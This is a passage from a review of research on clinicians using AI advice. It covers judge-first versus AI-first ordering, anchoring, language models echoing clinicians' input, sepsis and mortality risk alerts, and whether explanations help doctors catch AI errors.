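| Reported the finding, AI confidence 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| Reported the finding, AI confidence 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

(*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most.)

Findings just below and just above the 60% threshold should look similar to a radiologist, so a sharp rise in reporting at the threshold suggests that the flag influenced them. The rise was 28 points when radiologists saw the AI's flags first and 15 points when they judged first. Some of the rise may reflect differences between the X-rays, because the radiologists who judged first hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the flags. The larger rise in the AI-first group is still evidence of anchoring. It came mostly from findings that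 were not critical to the animal's health.

The accuracy figures suggest that radiologists who saw the AI's advice first followed more of it, both right and wrong. By these figures, showing the advice first improves overall accuracy if the AI is right about more than two-thirds of findings. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, and overall accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first. The experiment was too small to establish differences of this size, including the four-point gap when the AI was wrong.

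*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the physician judge first with having the AI judge first, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with physicians. The physician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then wrote a synthesis that listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Physicians could question it before submitting their final answers.

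The trial included 70 US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, who had an hour to answer up to six written cases. In one group, 27 physicians saw the model's analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical references, then gave the model the case and their answers.

Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI judged first and 82% when they did. The adjusted difference was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

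Both groups scored higher than the 75% that physicians reached with conventional resources alone. That baseline came from the initial answers of the group that judged first, so that group's improvement includes any benefit from taking a second look. After that group consulted the AI, its score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Everett and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice. In their main comparison, the model alone scored 87% and the physicians 75%, so judging in whichever order made physicians follow the model more would tend to raise their average score. The trial therefore can't show which order protects better against the model's errors.

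### When the clinician's answer changes the AI's advice

The order also affected what the model wrote. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it did, they compared 29 analyses from each group with the initial answers of physicians who had judged first. All three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in 48% of the analyses when the model had received those answers, and in 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

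A physician could mistake this overlap for independent confirmation. The overlap also makes the two orders harder to compare, because the groups received different advice. The AI-first group may have made better decisions because of the timing, or because the model's analysis added more to what the physicians already thought.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models in simulations with 61 published cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. When the list included the right diagnosis, the models named it 20.4 percentage points more often on average than they did alone, although they could have copied it from the list. When the list omitted it, they named it 5.4 percentage points less often.

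The models differed widely in how much accuracy they lost to misleading lists. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro showed no meaningful loss. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro in its high-reasoning setting. Telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy they had lost.

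A more reliable safeguard would be to withhold the clinician's answers from the model until it has produced its own analysis of the case. Everett and colleagues' instruction did not achieve this, because the model already had the physician's answers when it began.

### Why the results differ

One experiment clearly favoured judging first. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases without AI advice, with advice from the start, or with advice after an initial diagnosis. Those who judged first were the most accurate, and those without advice the least. Physicians who judged first were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis.

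The researchers attribute this to the physicians working through the clinical information more thoroughly and paying closer attention to the AI's reasoning. Fogliato and colleagues' software gave a confidence figure and a flag but no written explanation, which may be why judging first didn't help their radiologists use correct advice. Thinking aloud may also have made the physicians more careful than they would be in a clinic.

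The better order may also depend on how difficult the case is. *The Devil’s Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, diagnosed swallowing disorders from video in both orders. Judging first helped on cases of medium difficulty but could reduce accuracy on difficult ones. Seeing the AI first carried a risk of automation bias on simpler cases.

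The researchers attribute the losses on difficult cases to professional identity. A senior doctor who has already made a diagnosis may see the AI's disagreement as a challenge to their authority and resist it. A simpler possibility is that doctors are more often wrong on difficult cases, so any tendency to keep their first answer does more harm there, even if they don't feel threatened.

### What judging first costs

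The two studies that measured time found that asking clinicians for an initial answer caused little or no delay. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 seconds when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. Even a short delay could add up over a day of routine cases.

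The greater drawback may be that clinicians anchor on their own first answer. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 initial judgements, which was 5% of the judgements that differed from the AI's.

The reported accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how much this reduced accuracy. The final answers of the radiologists who judged first differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. Each finding was either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in every disagreement. The AI was 94% accurate overall and the radiologists 90%, so the AI was right in about 7.5 of those 11 percentage points and the radiologists in about 3.5. When the radiologists kept an answer that differed from the AI's, then, the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. The correct answers were majority votes among radiologists who often disagreed, so some of these apparent errors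 may have been defensible.

Other clinicians have been much more willing to revise their answers. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians an ECG and a video of an actor describing chest pain. The physicians answered four questions about risk, urgency and treatment. After each answer, they consulted GPT-4 and could then change what they had said. For the first two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they could chat with the model freely.

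The researchers randomly varied the actor to test for racial and gender bias. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Much of the gain came from the question about urgency, which only 12% of physicians answered correctly at first. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

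Committing to an answer didn't stop these physicians from changing it. But they all judged first, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better with the advice from the start. It also used only one patient scenario. GPT-4 received a written summary that mentioned a subtle ECG abnormality, which some physicians had apparently missed in the image. The researchers doubt that this explains the improvement, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

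Two further studies found that clinicians substantially revised their initial judgments after seeing the AI's output. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and then received AI alerts. In subtle cases, physicians who had initially missed the diagnosis requested a CT scan after the alert about two-thirds of the time. The alerts were all correct, so the study did not test whether physicians would resist a false one. A physician can also request a scan without fully accepting the AI's diagnosis.

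In the other study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior endocrinologists reconsidered difficult cases after reading the output of PULSE, a diagnostic system built on a language model. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in only 57% of the cases, so always following it would not have corrected all their errors. The endocrinologists also sometimes adopted its wrong suggestions.

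The difference in tasks may partly explain the contrast with the veterinary radiologists. Reconsidering one diagnosis is easier than revisiting 33 separate judgements on an X-ray. The software also gave those radiologists fewer reasons to change their minds than a language model's written answer would.

Having the clinician judge first may also benefit patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants reacted negatively to described consultations in which physicians used diagnostic AI, but not when the physician had assessed the patient before looking at the output.

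### Time pressure

A clinician in a hurry has less time to adjust away from an anchor or look for evidence against it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology professionals, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction on screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

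Because the two rounds were two weeks apart, participants were less likely to remember their first estimates and defend them. The researchers could then ask how far the second estimate had moved towards the AI. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 60% and the pathologist's final estimate is 40%, the pathologist has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points toward the AI's prediction, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

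In a statistical model of all the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. If the AI's prediction were 40 points higher, the final estimate would be about 16 points higher without the limit and 19 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the AI's weight as moderate anchoring, but a weight near 0.5 can also be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better result than relying on either one. Leaning more on the AI under time pressure can be sensible too, because a time limit makes the pathologist's estimate less accurate but doesn't affect the AI's. The average error without AI was 13.6 percentage points with unlimited time and 15.3 with the ten-second limit, compared with 11.7 and 12.2 with AI.

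The experiment also had no group that made both estimates without AI. A pathologist whose first estimate was too low by chance would probably give a higher one the second time, even without seeing the AI's prediction. If that prediction was roughly right, the correction would look like a move towards the AI. The measured weights may therefore overstate the AI's influence.

The danger of following the AI is clearer when an estimate decides what happens next. Some genetic tests are reliable only when at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, so an error that crosses this threshold can lead to a misleading result. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), a pathologist switched from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one, in line with a wrong prediction. In 29 others, a pathologist switched from the wrong side to the correct one after correct advice. Following the AI across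 the threshold therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the average error in percentage points fell.

The time limit did not make harmful switches more common, as there were 19 with it and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points versus 19.4), but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) also cautioned in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that a countdown differs from the pressure of a heavy caseload.

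In an emergency, clinicians may form a view before all the information has arrived. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support in simulated time-critical cases, in which participants could choose an answer while they observed the case or during a final decision period. When the AI summarised the information without recommending anything, 65% of final answers chosen during the decision period were right, compared with 55% of those chosen earlier. Without AI, 55% of the later answers and 56% of the earlier ones were right. Participants decided when to answer, so those who answered early may have differed in skill or faced different cases. If waiting did cause the improvement, requiring clinicians to judge first would work better when they could see the relevant facts before committing.

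## What do clinicians do with a risk forecast?

In most of the experiments described so far, the advice was an answer that the clinician could accept or reject. A risk forecast is harder to accept or reject because it is harder to check. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis of pneumonia can order another X-ray, but no bedside test shows whether a patient's risk of dying within 90 days is really 12%. The forecast also doesn't name an action, so a doctor who believes the 12% still has to decide whether to run more tests, change the treatment, move the patient to intensive care or do nothing.

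Researchers have mostly studied deployed forecasts by showing them to some clinicians and not to others, then comparing the care and outcomes of the two groups' patients. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the forecast, the clinician's response and the treatment, so it rarely shows whether clinicians trusted the forecast too much.

### High risk does not imply high benefit

A clinician with a list of forecasts may want to treat the patients at the top first. That is the best policy only if those patients gain the most from treatment, and a risk forecast doesn't show who gains. The benefit of a treatment is a difference between two risks:

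benefit = risk without treatment − risk with treatment

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without treatment | 40% | 10% |
| Risk of death with treatment | 38% | 5% |
| Benefit | 2 points | 5 points |
| Similar patients treated per death prevented | 50 | 20 |

(All figures invented.)

Patient A has four times the risk of patient B but benefits less than half as much from treatment. A hospital that could treat only 100 patients would prevent two deaths by treating patients like A, or five by treating patients like B. If the treatment also caused a fatal bleed in 3% of patients, which the table leaves out, it would raise A's risk of death by one percentage point but still lower B's by two.

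Ranking patients by risk works well when a treatment cuts everyone's risk by a similar fraction. If it cut both patients' risks by a fifth, A's risk would fall from 40% to 32% and B's from 10% to 8%, so A would gain four times as much. With these starting risks, A gains more as long as A's fractional reduction is more than a quarter of B's. In the table, A's reduction is only a tenth of B's (5% against 50%), so B gains more. This can happen when the sickest patients are dying of something the treatment doesn't affect.

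The risk without treatment is also uncertain, because forecasting models usually learn from patients who were already being treated, and a forecast that changes treatment can bring about or prevent the outcome it predicts.

### Forecasts with and without a recommended action

SUPPORT, an American trial published in 1995, tested whether better forecasts would change the care of 4,804 seriously ill patients at five teaching hospitals. Physicians in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving for up to six months, likely result of resuscitation and chance of severe disability. A specially trained nurse also talked with patients, families and physicians about the prognosis and the patient's wishes.

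The SUPPORT intervention changed little. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed their wishes about resuscitation with a physician, compared with 37% in the control group. The trial found no significant improvement in the timing of do-not-resuscitate orders, in pain, or in the number of days patients spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died. SUPPORT tested a nurse's work as well as the forecast. But physicians could still read the forecast, agree with it and carry on as before, because nothing in the ward's routine required a decision.

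Two studies by Kappen and colleagues come closer to separating a forecast from a recommendation. In *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription and the Incidence of Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting* (2014), they randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 patients, to see or not to see each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The screen showed the risk but did not suggest any drugs.

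The anaesthetists who saw the predicted risk gave about twice as many preventive drugs and directed them more towards high-risk patients. Nausea or vomiting still occurred in 41% of their patients, compared with 43% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial failed because the change in prescribing hardly helped patients, not because the anaesthetists ignored the forecast.

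In a 2015 study, Kappen and colleagues added a specific treatment recommendation to the predicted risk and compared 1,483 patients treated before and after the change. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients about 0.5 more preventive drugs each. The odds of nausea and vomiting fell by 40% (95% confidence interval 17% to 57%), and by 55% among high-risk patients. For a patient with the earlier control group's 43% risk, a 40% fall in the odds would lower the risk to about 31%.

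The contrast suggests that the recommendation mattered, perhaps because it showed the anaesthetist how much prevention was appropriate for a given risk. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison of the two displays, because the later study compared two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the fall.

Manz and colleagues (2020) used forecasts to prompt a different kind of action, conversations about end-of-life wishes, in a trial with 78 cancer clinicians and 14,607 patients. Software estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email comparing their number of these conversations with their colleagues' numbers, and a list of up to six high-risk patients due for a visit. They also received a text reminder on the day of the visit unless they had opted out. Groups of clinicians started the programme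 at different times in random order (a stepped-wedge design), so the researchers could compare visits with and without it.

With the programme, clinicians held such conversations at 15.2% of visits by high-risk patients, compared with 3.6% without it. A 2023 follow-up found that fewer of the patients who died received cancer drugs near the end of life (7.5%, compared with 10.4%), but it found no change in hospice enrolment, deaths in hospital or use of intensive care. The trial can't show how much the forecast contributed, because clinicians might have responded just as well to the emails and text messages if they had drawn up their own lists of patients.

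*Pancreatic Cancer Risk Assessment Tools in Primary Care* (Claridge, Cooke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies of software that estimates a patient's chance of having an undiagnosed cancer. In one study, general practitioners who tried a tool with actors as patients wanted to see diagnostic guidance first, with the numerical risk available if they needed it. Clinicians in another study said that competing priorities and a lack of resources kept them from following the tool's recommendations.

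### Sepsis alerts and alert fatigue

Hospitals have used forecasts most widely for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early antibiotics can save the patient's life, so a few hours' warning is valuable and clinicians have a fairly clear next step. Many systems send an alert when the forecast risk passes a threshold.

One widely used product performed poorly when outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, it flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and correctly left 83% of the others alone. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For every 1,000 hospital stays, those percentages give roughly the following counts:

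| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 |

(Calculated from the reported percentages.)

Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. After enough false alarms, clinicians stop looking closely at any alert, which is called alert fatigue. This is the opposite of over-reliance, because clinicians disregard true warnings along with false ones. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 article on the Epic Sepsis Model, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. If staff responded to 13% of the alerts in the table and couldn't tell which were genuine, they would respond to alerts for about three of the 66 patients with sepsis.

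The 13% doesn't show that staff behaved unreasonably, since a nurse who dismissed every alert in the table would be right 88% of the time. But missing a case of sepsis is much worse than checking a patient who doesn't have it. If a check takes ten minutes, finding one patient with sepsis takes about 80 minutes of work, which many hospitals would think worthwhile. The benefit also depends on whether staff already suspected sepsis in the patients the alerts correctly identified.

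Clinicians often already suspected sepsis when the Epic model flagged it. Using data from the whole hospital stay, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis in 87% of comparisons with a patient who didn't have it. That fell to 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, when chance alone would give 50%. The model's scores partly reflected doctors' existing concern, so an alert can be accurate without giving the doctor new information. Clinicians in a later study of SepsisLab, an experimental tool, also complained about an existing sepsis score.

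A hospital can cut false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but it then misses more patients. A better model improves this trade-off. *MultiCardioNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting deterioration in intensive care, cites a review of six studies in which statistical models required 4.9 assessments for each patient whose condition worsened, compared with 7.1 for older points-based scores. Hospitals must also choose who receives an alert. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review from July 2026, found that studies dealt inconsistently with this choice and with how much extra work the alerts created.

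TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, helps clinicians detect sepsis and manage its treatment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study based on interviews with 20 clinicians, describes a hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria. In a study at five hospitals, 6,877 patients with sepsis triggered a TREWS alert. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than among the other patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

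Those figures compare patients whose clinicians responded quickly to a TREWS alert with patients whose clinicians did not. All the patients had an alert, so the study did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an August 2026 systematic review, rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Clinicians may respond faster when a patient is more obviously infected or when the ward has more staff, and either could affect survival regardless of the software. The Epic article attributes much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. That explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on the same comparison.

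Another system, COMPOSER, sends its alerts to nurses in the emergency department. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that after COMPOSER was introduced, the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of cases in which staff completed the recommended set of early treatments rose by five points. The researchers compared the periods before and after, adjusting for seasons, patient mix and existing trends, but they could not rule out that other improvements in sepsis care contributed.

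A randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand, described in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, gives firmer evidence about what clinicians do. When staff had a machine-learning alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points. The alert mostly brought forward treatment patients would have received anyway, and these figures don't show whether earlier doses saved lives. Only three of the 11 sepsis-alert studies in the review measured the effect on care or patients.

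### Trials that measured deaths

The clearest randomised evidence that an AI forecast can reduce deaths comes from a trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues tested software that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of death. The software sent a warning when a patient scored higher than 95% of a reference population, which happened for about one in ten patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

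The warning said that the ECG indicated a high risk of mortality and, as The Educated Patient reports, asked the physician to "intensively attend to the patient's conditions". It named no disease, test or treatment. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The relative reduction was 17% (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%), so the true effect could be very small.

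That difference is about one fewer death per 140 patients in the alert group. Most of the reduction occurred among patients with high-risk ECGs. If all of it did, and they made up a tenth of the patients, the hospital prevented about one death for every 14 patients flagged. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, which is a likely reason fewer of them died, although Lin and colleagues say they don't yet know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths.

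The results by cause of death are puzzling. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. With about 800 high-risk patients in each group, that would be around two deaths against 19, too few to estimate the effect reliably. In the control group, a high ECG score also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer. Closer attention can help a patient with an undiagnosed infection, but it may do little for someone dying of advanced cancer, however accurate the forecast. Several of the researchers could profit if the software is used outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

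A related tool had no such effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a randomised trial published in 2025, tested an AI tool that uses ECGs to identify hospital patients whose hearts are probably pumping too little blood. The obvious next step for these patients is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Physicians ordered one for 17.1% of patients when they had the AI and 17.3% when they didn't, and the AI didn't increase orders even for patients it rated high-risk. Mortality was also similar, at 4.3% with the AI and 4.5% without it. Echocardiograms are familiar and easy to order, but that was evidently not enough to make physicians act on the forecast.

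CONCERN, an American system, forecasts whether a ward patient will deteriorate, using the notes and measurements that nurses enter. Nurses check a patient more often when something seems wrong, sometimes before the vital signs change. The software uses the frequency and timing of these checks to calculate a risk score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The whole care team sees the score as green, yellow or red.

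Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested CONCERN in two health systems in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Liu summarises the results, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, as showing that across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given moment in hospital was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. This doesn't mean that 35.6% fewer patients died. The American Medical Informatics Association adds that patients went home more than half a day earlier on average and had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, which suggests that staff responded to the warnings by moving patients sooner.

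CONCERN and the Epic model both learn from signs that staff are worried. Relying on these signs made the Epic model look worse under examination, but CONCERN does it deliberately. The Epic model's forecasts went to the doctors whose worry they reflected, whereas CONCERN's pass a bedside nurse's worry to colleagues who may not know about it. How much a forecast helps depends partly on what its reader already knows.

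An alert based on a much simpler score also reduced deaths. In the SCREEN trial (Arabi and colleagues, 2025), wards in five Saudi hospitals introduced an electronic sepsis alert in random order. The score counted three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Among about 60,000 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert after adjustment. Staff were 30% more likely to test a flagged patient's blood for lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids.

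Trajectory displays have a mixed record. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) set out to test CoMET software on a cardiology ward. CoMET draws each patient as a comet whose position shows the current risk and whose tail shows how that risk has changed over recent hours. The trial included 10,422 patients and assigned groups of beds to have the display or not. Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe, Clark and colleagues later reported that the display and a staff education programme did not improve patients' outcomes.

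Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, which undermined the comparison. They tended to move sicker patients to the displays, and the researchers removed patients from the analysis when they moved. This would have left the control beds with healthier patients than at the start, which could have hidden a benefit. The transfers also show that staff valued the display enough to move patients because of it, although the trial gives no evidence that it helped those patients.

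An earlier display from the same university did reduce deaths. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (Moorman, 2022) traces CoMET's approach to this display, a monitor for premature babies that detects abnormal heart-rate patterns that often precede sepsis. In a randomised trial of about 3,000 very small babies, published in 2011, 8.1% died when staff could see its score and 10.2% when they could not. The trial's main outcome, days alive and off a ventilator, did not improve significantly. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* (Spaeder, Lee and colleagues) reports fewer cardiac arrests in a children's intensive care unit after CoMET was introduced, but the fall was not statistically significant.

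Many newer tools have not reached this stage. In *Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool*, Tome, Laurent and colleagues (2026) tested a forecast of harm to the baby during labour with 26 British midwives and doctors. The final version scored 85.8 out of 100 for usability at the two hospitals that tried it, and a score above 80 counts as excellent. Staff also liked CoMET, so a good usability score is weak evidence that patients will benefit.

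### Accuracy or action?

To find out why some forecasts saved lives, a researcher could give some wards an accurate forecast and others a cruder one, and also give half the wards in each group a recommended action. None of these trials did this, so the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

The SCREEN trial suggests that a forecast doesn't need to be sophisticated to help patients. A nurse could calculate its score by hand, and deaths fell when a computer calculated it for every patient and staff responded with tests and fluids. The two nausea studies also suggest that the benefit depends on the action taken, since outcomes improved only when the risk came with a recommendation.

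But deaths fell in the trials of the Taiwan alerts, the coloured CONCERN scores and the monitor for premature babies, even though none of these tools prescribed a treatment. This is possibly because doctors and nurses already know what to do for a hospital patient who may be deteriorating. They examine the patient, repeat the tests, watch more closely and call intensive care if necessary. Physicians in SUPPORT faced a harder task, because a poor prognosis called for a painful conversation and perhaps for less treatment. The heart-scan trial doesn't fit this explanation well, since ordering an echocardiogram is routine.

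Accuracy still determines where the extra attention goes. Suppose closer attention lowers any patient's risk of death by 31%, the reduction Lin and colleagues found among patients with high-risk ECGs. If the software had flagged patients at random, their average risk would have been 4.3%, and 100 warnings would have prevented about 1.3 deaths. By the rough estimate above, 100 real warnings prevented about seven. Random warnings would also have exposed far more patients to intensive care they didn't need, and staff would probably have learned to ignore the warnings.

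It is still unknown how much more accuracy a hospital needs than simpler methods offer. In the Taiwanese trial, patients with high ECG scores tended to have a fast heart rate and a poor score on an ordinary bedside warning scale. A control group whose physicians received the same urgent message, but triggered by the bedside scale, would show whether the AI added anything beyond the message itself.

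Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, have moved from forecasting deterioration to models that recommend treatments for it. This would supply the action that a risk forecast leaves out, but to choose well between patients like A and B, a model has to estimate how much each would gain from the treatment. A forecast of who is likely to die doesn't contain that information.

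## Do explanations help clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Many researchers have hoped that clinicians would spot more of an AI's errors if they could see its reasons. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in its data only because doctors had admitted them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would underestimate the danger to patients with asthma. If the screen listed asthma as a reason for a low score, most doctors would see that something was wrong. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar case, in which a model for intensive care used a visit from a priest as a strong predictor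 of death.

The rival account is that a fluent explanation persuades people whether or not its conclusion is right. A doctor who reads that a shadow at the base of the lung suggests pneumonia may feel that they have checked the diagnosis, when they have only read an argument for it. If this account is correct, explanations should raise doctors' accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. If explanations instead help doctors spot errors, accuracy should rise in both cases. Average accuracy can't distinguish the two accounts, so experiments have to measure the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong advice.

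Most experiments use one of a few kinds of explanation. A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A feature ranking lists inputs such as age or blood pressure by how much each raised or lowered the prediction. A written explanation gives reasons in sentences, usually generated by a language model.

### Heat maps

The best-known clinical test is a vignette study from 2023, before written explanations became common. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible for cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model's predictions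 and some with a deliberately biased model's predictions. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

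The maps from a biased model could highlight parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as bone, which should have made the error easier to catch. But the maps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and even that could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for their benefit ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial rules out that heat maps restored clinicians to their unaided accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the maps are useless.

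A heat map is often ambiguous even to a careful reader. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) points out that a highlighted region may contain both a suspicious skin feature and a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. The dermatologist can't tell from the colour which one influenced the model. In that study, explanations made clinicians trust the system and their own diagnoses more, but did not make those diagnoses more accurate.

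Average results can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimate. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation based on comparisons with other images, but this further drop was not statistically significant. Some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them.

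### Written reasons

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested written explanations with 257 medical students in Wuhan, who made 3,855 prescribing decisions. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice and then divided the points again. About half, chosen at random, also saw the model's reasoning. The advice was right in 73% of cases, and students earned more for accurate answers.

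When the advice was right, students without explanations gave the correct drug an average probability of 87.4%, and those with explanations gave it 93.7%. When the advice was wrong, the averages were 14.3% without explanations and 9.4% with them. Explanations thus raised the correct drug's average probability by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts.

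Overall, the students were still 3.3 points more accurate with explanations, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. If the two effects stayed the same for other AI systems, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than 44% of cases. Explanations could therefore improve a hospital's results even though they make the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

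When students initially ranked the correct drug first but the AI then recommended a different one, they assigned the correct drug an average of 36% without an explanation and 21% with one. The recommendation alone probably caused most of the harm, since these students had all started with the right answer. Explanations helped most when students started with the wrong answer and received correct advice. These students assigned the correct drug 88% with an explanation and 75% without one.

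Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a student would have to think the AI was to justify each change of mind. Suppose a student gives 30% to the drug that the AI goes on to recommend. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, the student's new probability should be

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) = 82%

A student who moves to 93% instead is treating the AI as about 88% accurate. The average implied accuracy for each group was as follows:

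| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
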